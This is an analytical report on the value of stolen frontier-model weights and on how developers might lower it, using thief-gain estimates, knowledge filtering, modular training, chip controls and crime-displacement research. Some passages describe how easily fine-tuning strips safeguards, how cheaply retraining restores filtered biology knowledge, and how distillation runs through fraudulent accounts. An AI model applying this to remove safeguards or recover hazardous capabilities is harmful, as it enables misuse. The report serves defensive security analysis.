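A watermark does little against an intelligence service that never lets outsiders use its stolen model. But the copy is only worth stealing if it gives the service something it couldn't get legally, and a developer can try to reduce that gain. In the earlier formula, V = s × A × T, the gain depends on how much of the model's function the copy keeps (s), its yearly advantage over the thief's best alternative (A) and how many years that advantage lasts (T). The estimates below assume the thief has a complete copy and any key needed to run it, so s is 1.

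### Hardware for one user and for millions

A frontier model needs almost as much hardware to serve one user as to serve a small office, because all of its weights have to be in memory before it can answer anyone. Developers of closed models don't publish their models' hardware requirements, so the best guide is Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights are in blocks called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer. But different tokens use different experts, so all the experts must stay loaded.

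AMD (2026) ran Kimi K3, a 1.56-terabyte file, on one server with eight of its MI355X processors. The model and one extremely long conversation filled about 71% of the server's memory. AMD made no claims about speed. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran the model on 32 older H100s for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month. Both companies sell hardware or access to it, so they have an interest in making the model look easy to run. Northflank, a hosting company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for a production service.

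Serving millions of people costs far more. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the cost for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. These totals include training, so they overstate the cost of serving customers, but a thief still could not build a rival to Claude on a few rented servers. Anthropic plans to spend far more, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

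Hardware costs are a serious barrier to a thief who wants to serve a mass market but hardly hinder one who wants to break into a hundred companies.

### How soon other models catch up

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January 2026.

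Other measures give longer lags. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months, at the upper end of AISI's estimate of four to seven. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The models' training data may have included the public questions, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

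The individual scores on Epoch AI's index also suggest that open models lag closed ones by more than four months. Kimi K2.6, the strongest open model in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5, which was then eight months old, but below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* compares the model of that name with two leading closed models of mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 scored 42 on SWE-Marathon, a set of long software tasks, while Fable 5 scored 35 and Sol scored 39. On CritPt, a hard reasoning test, Kimi K3 scored 23.4, Fable 5 scored 28.6 and Sol scored 32.3. Someone who stole either closed model in July 2026 would have gained an advantage over Kimi K3 in some kinds of work but not in others.

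Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, apparently because of its safeguards, and Moonshot notes that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. A thief could remove the safeguards, so a stolen copy of a closed model may perform better than the public version.

Closed models also overtake one another quickly. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 passed Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days. GPT-5.2 Pro kept its lead for eight weeks at most, and GPT-5.4 Pro for seven. Some of these leads were about a point, well within the uncertainty of the scores, so the exact dates are unreliable. But a company selling a stolen model would probably face an equal or better competitor within a couple of months.

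The stolen copy also becomes poor value to run. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's frontier quickly. After that, a thief still using the stolen model would be paying for a large cluster to do what a small free model could do.

### Worked values for three thieves

The following values rest on invented assumptions and a few real figures, so they are useful mainly for comparing the thieves.

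The criminal group already uses an open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, to break into companies. Suppose the stolen model would bring in $10 million a year more than the open-weight model, cost $2 million a year more to run, and keep its advantage for six months. V is then (10 - 2) × 0.5, or $4 million.

The rival company sells access to the stolen model. In early 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $32.6 billion a year. If the rival won sales equal to 2% of that, it would take in about $650 million a year. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost 55% of its revenue. If the rival spent the same share, it would have about $290 million a year left, or about $97 million over four months.

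The state has data centres with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s. That is half a per cent of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI puts at about 20 million H100s. At 32 processors per copy, it could run 3,125 copies. Suppose each copy handles 50 tasks at once, and each task yields work worth $1 an hour more than the best free model would produce on the same chips. The advantage is then

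3,125 × $50 × 8,760 hours = $1.37 billion a year

and V over six months is about $680 million.

| | Criminal group | Rival company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best alternative | Free model without safeguards | Its own weaker model | Free model on the same chips |
| Yearly gain | $10 million | $650 million | $1.37 billion |
| Extra yearly running cost | $2 million | $360 million | None |
| Length of advantage | 6 months | 4 months | 6 months |
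| V | $4 million | $97 million | $680 million |

Halving T would halve V for all three thieves, but each thief's estimate is most sensitive to a different factor. For the criminal group, that factor is A, because the free model is already good at the job. If the stolen model added $3 million to the group's takings instead of $10 million, V would fall to $0.5 million.

For the company, it is T. If a better model came out after seven weeks, V would be about $39 million. Many customers would take longer than that to change suppliers.

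For the state, it is the number of chips, which sets the maximum value of A. With 10,000 H100s instead of 100,000, V would be $68 million.

If an attempt costs $100,000 and the thief expects no penalty, the criminal group needs a 2.5% chance of success to break even, while the state needs about 0.015%. A developer might therefore lower V enough to deter criminals but not nearly enough to deter a state. The table also leaves out extortion and any purposes with no monetary value.

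### Ord's argument about running costs

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues that stolen weights become less valuable as models use more inference compute, the computing power spent answering each question. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, scored better on difficult mathematics when given more inference compute. Ord cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve results as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training compute, though the gains often level off after a few more tenfold increases.

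*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers a future in which training stays at roughly the level of GPT-5 while inference compute grows a hundredfold. A thief would get the weights for nothing but still have to pay the full cost of running the model. The same chips could run only a hundredth as many copies. In the state example, that would leave 31 copies and a V of about $7 million, if the advantage of each copy stayed the same.

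High running costs reduce the share of costs that a thief avoids, but not the amount. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and running it costs $100 million a year. A company that steals the model instead of training its own avoids 91% of the first year's costs. If running it costs $10 billion a year, the company avoids only 9%, but it still saves $1 billion. If the thief could instead use a free model that needs just as much inference, the running costs cancel out, leaving only the limit on how much the thief can do with its chips.

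That limit matters less if the thief needs only a few uses. Ord makes this objection too, citing someone who wants information for a chemical or biological weapon. More inference could increase this danger, because weaker models could reach the necessary capability if someone spent enough on each answer.

*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* is more optimistic and expects terrorist groups to struggle to pay for much output from an expensive model. Whether they would depends on the price. GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in cost $168 in AISI's test, and a crime syndicate could easily afford a hundred times that, or $16,800. The paper's optimism therefore seems weakly supported, at least for cyberattacks.

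Thieves don't have to keep running the model at scale to benefit from it. They could study the weights for clues to how the developer made them, or fine-tune the copy for a specialized job. They could also generate many expensive answers and train a cheaper model on them. Ord notes reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for its successor, o3. Thieves could do the same with a stolen model, paying for the expensive answers once instead of continually.

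OpenAI's reported method also suggests that developers may come to use most of the extra inference during training. The weights would then contain the resulting improvements and be more valuable to steal. Ord considers the consequences of this path ambiguous. The first version of his *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) said that heavier inference after release would lower the importance of securing weights, and the October version says it would do so "somewhat".

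*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* points out that a model that relies on inference may be smaller than an equally capable one that doesn't, so a cap on outgoing data would protect it less well. Relying on inference might therefore lower V but raise q, the chance of getting a copy.

### Keeping the strongest model off most servers

A developer can answer most requests with a smaller model on many servers and keep its strongest model at a few well-guarded sites. This works best if the smaller model is no better than models anyone can download.

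Some commercial models meet that condition. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Mini in March 2026, it scored 148.7 on Epoch AI's index, while Kimi K2.5, already free to download, scored 148.2. Stealing GPT-5.4 Mini would have gained a thief almost nothing in general ability. Stealing the full GPT-5.4, which scored 156.1, would have gained them more. But a developer can't assume that a model is safe to expose because it is the small one in the range. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from the company's faster and cheaper line, scored 156.3 in May 2026, nearly five points above the best open model.

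Customers with hard problems would lose most from this arrangement. They might have to wait longer or pay more for the strongest model, and an outage at one site would affect more of them. The developer would lose revenue if those customers switched to a competitor that put its best model everywhere. The smaller file would also be quicker to steal, but that matters little if it is worth as little as GPT-5.4 Mini would have been.

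### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can also remove particular abilities from the exposed model, most thoroughly by keeping the relevant text out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon, training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

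Researchers then tried to restore the filtered-out knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps, whereas training had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

This is a good result, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 processors. That would cost about $70 at the $2 an hour Hyperstack charged for each older H100. A frontier model would cost much more to retrain, but a company or state could also afford to retrain on far more than 305 million tokens.

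Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and did well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of chosen subjects, helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a prompt that supplied the information. A thief who has the right papers therefore needs the model to know much less. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the papers could also read them without the model, so the model may not add much.

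Honest users lose some useful knowledge as well. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the classifier used in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. The other 56% may include material a vaccine researcher needs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a version connected to a restricted library, which would work because filtered models can still use information in the documents they are given.

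### Knowledge in removable parts

A developer can also train a model so that knowledge of one subject collects in a reserved set of weights that can be removed later, instead of discarding the text on that subject. Shilov and colleagues do this by controlling which weights change during training. Examples marked as biology change only the reserved weights. On examples marked as safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unmarked examples can change any of the weights, though in practice those about biology mostly change the reserved ones. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

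They tested the method on a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, and measured how much biology text it took to bring the model back to an ordinary model's level:

| Method | Retraining needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
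| Reserved weights | 92 million tokens |

Training on general knowledge was 6% slower. Applied to GPT-4's reported training cost, that would be about $5 million.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of up to 5 billion weights with a separate module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. The results were close to those of filtering the data and training a new model for each set of permissions, but took a fifth as much training. The method also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With only half the data labelled, it left the model about as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while filtering left it about as good as one 85% of the way through. But they tested resistance to only about half a million tokens of retraining, and they expect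 a more determined attacker to recover part of the knowledge even from filtered models.

Their design is convenient because one installation can serve everyone, with modules switched on for approved users. But anyone who steals a copy of the installation also gets the modules and can switch them on. To reduce V, the developer would have to keep the modules off the exposed servers and run them somewhere better protected, which would give up some of the convenience.

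Both methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead start with a finished mixture-of-experts model, add new experts, and train the model so that hazardous knowledge moves into them. Removing these experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-weight model, lowered its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points, while its general knowledge score changed by less than 3 points.

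With the new method, 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning raised the hazardous score from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best existing unlearning method, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. Guessing gives about 25%. The comparison is too favourable to the new method as a defence against theft, because its model is fine-tuned with the removable experts still attached. They can absorb much of the knowledge that returns before the developer removes them. A thief with only the reduced copy would train it without the experts, and might recover more.

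In all these cases, subjects that overlap with useful work are the hardest to separate, and Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate them cleanly. This is a particular problem for hacking, since a model that is good at finding software bugs is useful to both programmers and attackers. The criminal group in the example would gain from exactly the skills that a developer is least willing to remove. Removing biology knowledge would barely change V for any of the three thieves, though it would reduce the harm if someone stole the model to misuse that knowledge.

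### Training a model to resist tampering

Removing a stolen model's refusals is much easier than restoring knowledge it lacks. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals survive harmful fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion weights, including five with extra defences. It tried nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each, and counted only results that reduced general ability by no more than 10%.

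Every model failed against at least one kind of tampering. Each model's worst result was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied with harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of retraining, while outside testers usually break them within several hundred.

Few developers have published such tests on large models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model with published results for harmful fine-tuning before release. On current evidence, a developer should assume that a thief will get a model that refuses nothing. These safeguards inconvenience some honest users and do little to reduce s for a thief who has a little time.

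### Chip controls and wider access

Export controls restrict sales of advanced processors to certain countries. In the state example, V is proportional to the number of chips, so controls that halved the state's chip supply would reduce V from $680 million to $340 million. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that even after a theft, the country with the most chips and electricity could stay ahead by running the model more.

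Renting the chips abroad would be risky for the thief. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If those five checked their largest customers, a thief would have fewer places to run thousands of copies. But the remaining 29% is equivalent to nearly 6 million H100s, almost 60 times what the state in the example has.

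Chip controls can also increase the motive for theft. A state that can't buy enough chips to train a frontier model has more reason to steal one, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Suppose controls halve the state's chips but also weaken the other models it can use. Suppose each copy of the stolen model is then worth $80 an hour more than those alternatives, instead of $50, and the advantage lasts nine months instead of six. V would rise to about $820 million, a fifth more than without controls.

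That outcome is plausible partly because many of the strongest open-weight models, including Kimi and GLM, come from Chinese companies. If controls slowed those companies, the free alternatives would be worse, and a stolen frontier model would be worth more to criminals outside China too. Controls therefore make theft less attractive only if limiting the thief's chips lowers the value of a stolen copy by more than weaker alternatives raise it. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for model theft.

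Chip controls do very little against small-scale use. No government can reliably keep eight or even 32 processors away from a criminal group. The supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents on frontier models at once. One per cent of that memory would be enough for at least 330,000 agents.

Wider legal access also reduces A. A company that can rent a frontier model at a reasonable price has little reason to risk its business by stealing one. Approved access for security researchers or biologists could meet some of the demand for leaked copies. Wider access reduces A less for a state that doesn't want an American company to see its prompts, and not at all for a gang whose requests the company would refuse.

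Wide access also lets more people misuse the model or train their own on its answers. In the extreme case, a developer could publish the weights. V would fall to zero, because nobody needs to steal a free file, but every thief in the table would have the model. A developer that mainly fears losing sales might accept that for an old model. For one that fears misuse, publishing would create the same risk that preventing theft was meant to avoid.

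## Crime displacement: what happens when offenders are blocked

A thief who can't get one developer's weights, or no longer thinks they are worth the trouble, may go after something else. Criminologists call this displacement. The evidence on ordinary crime mostly contradicts what was long the standard objection to locks and guards, that burglars who need money will just move on to the next house. But several of the exceptions involve offenders who resemble the people a developer has most reason to fear.

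### Six forms of displacement, and its opposite

Blocked offenders can change six things about a crime. Most of the examples of ordinary crime below come from *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?*, a briefing by the European Union Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN).

| What changes | Ordinary crime | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A pickpocket moves from the train station to the bus station | The thief attacks a copy in another data centre |
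| Time | A pickpocket waits for the patrol to leave | The thief waits for a holiday, when fewer people are reading the alerts |
| Target | Pickpockets turn from students to elderly people | The thief tries another developer |
| Method | Pickpockets start to distract their victims | The thief bribes an employee instead of breaking into the network |
| Offence | Pickpockets take up shoplifting | The thief steals customer data and demands a ransom |
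| Offender | A new drug dealer replaces one in prison | Another group takes up a plan that the first abandoned |

The opposite of displacement is a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among people or places that a measure doesn't protect. Offenders rarely know exactly what a measure covers. Some overestimate its reach, and others decide that finding an unprotected target would take too much effort. EUCPN therefore suggests that towns publicize new security cameras without naming every location. An AI developer could similarly announce that it encrypts and marks its models without saying which servers don't have these protections yet.

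Stopping a theft of weights can also protect other companies more directly, because the thief can't use the stolen model in the next break-in.

Displacement can still leave people better off. Suppose a scheme prevents 100 burglaries that would each have done £3,000 of harm, and the burglars instead commit 100 shop thefts that each do £200 of harm. The number of crimes stays the same, but the total harm falls from £300,000 to £20,000. Criminologists call this benign displacement. The outcome is even better if a gang fails to steal a frontier model and goes back to the open-weight model it was already using, because it does no more harm than before.

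Displacement is malign when the new crime is worse than the old one. EUCPN gives the example of shop security that reduces shoplifting but leads to more robberies of delivery vehicles. Displacement would also be malign if a gang gave up hacking a developer and threatened an engineer's family instead.

### The weighted displacement quotient

To measure displacement, researchers have to work out what would have happened without the scheme. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced a simple way to do this, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It uses the number of crimes in three areas before and after the scheme. The target area gets the scheme. The buffer area, usually a ring around the target, is where displaced crime would be most likely to go. The control area is a similar place that the scheme shouldn't affect,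 so it shows the general trend. The quotient is

WDQ = change in (buffer ÷ control) / change in (target ÷ control)

Here is an invented example:

| Burglaries | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Target area | 200 | 100 |
| Buffer area | 100 | 90 |
| Control area | 500 | 400 |

The target's ratio to the control falls from 0.4 to 0.25, a change of -0.15. The buffer's ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.225, a change of +0.025. Dividing the second change by the first gives a WDQ of about -0.17.

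The minus sign means displacement, even though burglary fell in the buffer. It fell by only 10% there, compared with 20% in the control area, which suggests that the buffer would have had 80 burglaries without the scheme, but it had 90. Likewise, the target area would have had 160, but it had 100. The scheme therefore prevented 60 burglaries in the target area and moved 10 of them to the buffer, and 10 divided by 60 is 0.17. The net gain is 50 burglaries prevented, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls the total net effect.

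If the scheme worked in the target area, a positive WDQ indicates diffusion. A value between 0 and -1 means that displacement cancelled part of the gain, and a value below -1 means that displacement exceeded the gain.

Cahill (2011) stresses in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* that the quotient is only descriptive. It doesn't show whether a change is larger than chance would produce, and its result can depend on where the researcher draws the ring around a site. Cahill applied it to the rebuilding of five American public housing sites, with rings reaching 1,000 and 2,000 feet from each site. The results for Washington, D.C., consistently suggested diffusion, while those for Milwaukee were mixed and included some displacement.

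Nobody could calculate a weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) for model weights. There are too few known thefts, and the buffer zone would be hard to define because it would have to include everything a blocked thief might try instead, most of which isn't close to the original target in any useful sense.

### What the reviews found

The main review of situational measures is by Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They found 102 evaluations that had looked for displacement or diffusion, or had at least reported enough for a reviewer to look. Many evaluations covered several areas or types of crime, so the 102 yielded 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of these and diffusion in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives a breakdown by type, which adds up to 572:

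| Type | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

The near-tie between displacement and diffusion depends heavily on the first row. Without it, displacement appears in 84 of the remaining 300 observations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). Distance doesn't matter much to someone who steals weights over a network, so the other four rows are more relevant, and they are less encouraging. Some of those rows contain few observations, though, and researchers may have looked for a change of timing mainly where they already suspected one.

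The percentages also don't measure how much crime moved. Only 13 of the studies had enough data to compare spatial displacement with the scheme's own effect. In those, displacement tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area, so the schemes were still worthwhile on average. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many of the 102 studies had weak designs, and that the reviewers recorded evidence "consistent with" displacement, which is well short of proof.

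Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, did a similar review of police operations in small areas, such as extra patrols and crackdowns. Of 44 studies, 39% reported displacement to nearby places and 55% reported none. Sixteen studies had enough data to combine statistically. Some of these offered several possible comparisons, so the review calculated a best and a worst case. Converted from odds ratios, the results were:

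| | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Crime in the treated areas, relative to control areas | 28% lower | 13% lower |
| Crime in the surrounding areas, relative to control areas | 12% lower | 4% lower |

The 4% fall is too small to distinguish from no change, but even the worst case shows no sign that crime generally moved to nearby areas. A 2014 review combined 20 studies of schemes covering areas larger than crime hot spots and found no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

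A later review, CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, covers studies published up to March 2021. It found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that had looked for it, or 55%, compared with 26% of observations in Guerette and Bowers. Much of the difference probably comes from counting studies instead of observations. Guerette and Bowers averaged between five and six observations per study, and a study with several observations has several chances to find displacement.

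CREST nevertheless concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, because 30 of the 33 studies that measured diffusion found it. This is weak support, because researchers may tend to mention diffusion only when they notice it, which would inflate the share of positive findings. In the 2011 review, 43% of studies reported diffusion, 5% reported that there was none, and most of the rest hadn't examined it.

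The most serious challenge to the optimistic view comes from a large experiment in Bogotá, Colombia. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes how the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Crime appears to have fallen modestly on the treated streets but moved nearby, especially property crime. Blattman and colleagues could rule out a total reduction of more than 2%. An experiment with patrols and services in one city doesn't overturn decades of work on locks and tags, but random assignment on this scale is much better evidence than a typical before-and-after comparison.

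### What the studies can miss

Most studies of place look only at the streets around the scheme. In the invented example above, the researcher would have noticed the 10 burglaries that moved into the buffer. But if the scheme had scattered all 60 across a city with 6,000 burglaries a year, the city's total would have risen by only 1%. Random variation typically changes a total of that size by about 77 (the square root of 6,000), so the researcher would probably have reported no displacement even though all 60 burglaries had moved.

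A change of method or offence is harder to detect because researchers have to know what to look for. After one British scheme gated off the backs of houses, burglars gradually began to use the front doors more. A researcher who only counted burglaries would have missed this change, but would have reached the same conclusion about the gates because burglary still fell substantially.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that offenders may move to another police force's area, or take up crimes that are hard to detect or that victims seldom report, such as internet fraud and shoplifting. Its figures may therefore undercount displacement. Finding no displacement is good evidence against a large shift to nearby streets, but weak evidence against other kinds of displacement.

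These gaps matter more for weight theft than for burglary. If a state gave up on stealing from one developer and secretly stole a competitor's model, the public record would look the same as if it had given up altogether.

### Bank guards, chip cards and metal detectors

Bank robbers plan their crimes and want money, so they are a closer match than pickpockets for a criminal gang that might steal model weights. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2021), in *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, used the dates and locations of all Italian bank robberies over a decade and records of when banks hired and dismissed security guards. A guard lowered a bank's chance of being robbed by 35–40%, but more than half of that reduction was offset by additional robberies at nearby banks without guards.

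Hidden car trackers, by contrast, protected other people's cars too, probably because thieves couldn't tell which cars had them. A robber can see which bank has a guard and walk to another. Developers that publish detailed security ratings may face the same problem as the banks if a thief can use the ratings to pick the weakest company.

Payment card fraud is a well-known example of offenders changing their method. The magnetic stripe on older cards was easy to copy, while a chip holds a secret key that is very hard to extract. But the chip only protects purchases made with the card in a reader. After Britain introduced chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s, fraud with lost and stolen cards fell, while fraud by internet, phone and post grew, because those purchases required only the card's details. Criminals also copied the magnetic stripes of British cards and used the copies in countries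 that hadn't yet adopted chips.

Online shopping was expanding quickly, so remote fraud would have grown even without chip cards. Displacement therefore explains only part of the increase. The case is still a useful warning about encrypted weights, because it shows that a measure can protect an object very well and still leave criminals another route to the same money.

Terrorists are the best-studied example of highly motivated offenders. American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, argue that the switch makes sense because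 taking hostages on the ground also brings publicity, ransoms and prisoner releases. The switch may have increased the harm, since kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings did.

CrimeSolutions reports a rough estimate from a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, which combined five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by about 6 per period while other attacks rose by about 6.8, and the combined change was not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions rates airport screening "Promising", but that rating covers only hijackings and does not show that screening reduced terrorism overall.

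The estimates are less reliable than they look. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, and adding hijackings and assassinations together treats them as equally harmful. Later research on groups that had already attacked aircraft found a complicated mixture of displacement and diffusion. Terrorism also rises and falls for other reasons, so metal detectors may not account for all of the increase in kidnappings after 1973.

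Hijackers later found ways around the detectors as well. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe plastic guns and a series of hijackings in the early 1980s in which people seeking asylum in Cuba threatened to light bottles of supposedly flammable liquid. The detectors had still kept most hijackers off planes for several years, but they needed updating.

Fortifying American embassies is probably the closest parallel to guarding a data centre well. Enders and Sandler found that in the long run it led fewer attackers to seize buildings and take hostages but increased assassinations, because attackers who couldn't get into the embassies went after diplomats outside.

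Something similar but less violent happened at the port of Rotterdam. CREST reports that after the port improved its security, employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by helping organized criminals bypass checks or supplying them with information and access cards. A developer that makes its servers very hard to hack should likewise expect more attempts to recruit its staff, so it should reduce the number of people who can access the weights before or while it strengthens the network.

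### When displacement is likely

Strong motives make displacement more likely. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 book, only 43% said they would look for another target if something prevented a burglary. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects opportunists to be less persistent than career criminals, people who steal for money, and people with an addiction. In the working-paper version of the Bogotá study, Blattman and colleagues suggest that property crime moved more easily than violent crime because the motive for property crime lasts longer than a moment of anger. An intelligence service with orders to obtain a frontier model has a longer-lasting motive than any of these offenders.

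Displacement also depends on whether offenders have an alternative that serves their purpose almost as well. When thieves in London turned to older cars after steering locks arrived, they lost very little, because an old car is just as good for a ride home. In contrast, an underage drinker may have nowhere else to go if the one lax shop in town starts checking ages.

The remaining condition is that switching must be easy. Burglars prefer streets they know and methods they have used before, so displacement normally decreases with distance. Organized groups have more money and contacts, and EUCPN expects them to move crime between regions or even countries. Distance hardly matters to hackers, but unfamiliar software and methods can hinder them. AI models that can break into networks unaided are reducing that obstacle.

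The thief's calculation shows how these conditions combine. In the earlier estimates, a stolen frontier model was worth $4 million to a criminal group and $680 million to a state, and an attempt cost $100,000. Suppose each has a 5% chance of stealing the best model and expects no penalty. Both would come out ahead on average, the group by $100,000 and the state by $33.9 million. The developer then improves its security so much that neither has a realistic chance. A competitor's model is worth a fifth less to each thief, and they would have a 3% chance of getting it:

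| | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the competitor's model | $3.2 million | $544 million |
| Expected value at a 3% chance | $96,000 | $16.3 million |
| Expected net gain after the $100,000 cost | -$4,000 | $16.2 million |

The group gives up, and the state moves on to the competitor, as it would even if switching cost another $10 million. The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. An offender who expected little profit from the original crime will often find the next-best option unprofitable, whereas one who expected a huge profit can accept a much worse option and still profit.

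The leading closed models are close substitutes, since the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands within weeks. One developer's security improvements may therefore protect that developer much more than they protect the public. Common security requirements for all frontier developers would leave thieves with fewer easy alternatives, as Germany's steering-lock rule did. Thieves could still switch to another method, such as bribery, or to another offence. They may not need anyone's weights if distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, gives them enough of what they want.

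Insiders who are blocked are less likely than outsiders to target another company instead. An engineer who can no longer copy the weights has no access to a competitor's servers, and getting a job there would take months. If the motive is a grudge against one employer, stealing a competitor's model wouldn't satisfy it. The more realistic risk is a different offence against the same employer, such as leaking documents or describing the company's methods from memory.

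## What thieves can take instead of the weights

A thief who can't copy a developer's weights can still get much of what they are good for. The thief can train another model on the developer's answers, use somebody else's account, learn the developer's techniques, or copy a similar model from a company that guards it less well. Most of these provide less than a full copy would, but they are easier to get. The ratings below are rough judgments:

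| What the thief takes | Cost | Capability gained | Secrecy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the weights | An intrusion or a bribe, plus processors | The whole model, with removable safeguards | High if the thief runs it privately | High, and the developer can't undo it |
| Answers for distillation | Up to a few million dollars, plus training | Some of the model's skills | Low, because the developer receives the prompts | High if the new model is strong and has weak safeguards |
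| Access through a stolen account | Almost nothing | The whole model until the account closes | Low, for the same reason | Limited by the safeguards |
| Know-how | A salary or a spy | Cheaper training of future models | Medium | Slow to appear, but lasting |
| Weights from a weaker holder | Less than from the best-protected developer | A whole model, possibly an older one | High | Depends on the model |

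### Training on another model's answers

Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model, is the best publicly documented of these. In the original version of the method, the new model learned to match the probabilities that the old one gave to possible next tokens. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 Interconnects post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that customers can't do this because developers don't show them the necessary information. A thief with the weights could, so a stolen copy would also be more useful for distillation than customer access.

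A model's answers are cheap to collect. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Anthropic has accused people affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange used 10,000–25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumed when estimating the size of earlier campaigns, the accounts would have collected 288–720 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost $2.9–7.2 million. Uren reports that Chinese customers can pay 70–90% below official prices through a grey market, which would reduce the bill to between $0.3 million and $2.2 million. Alibaba would still have to pay to train its own model, an expense that someone with stolen weights avoids.

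### The September 2026 advisory

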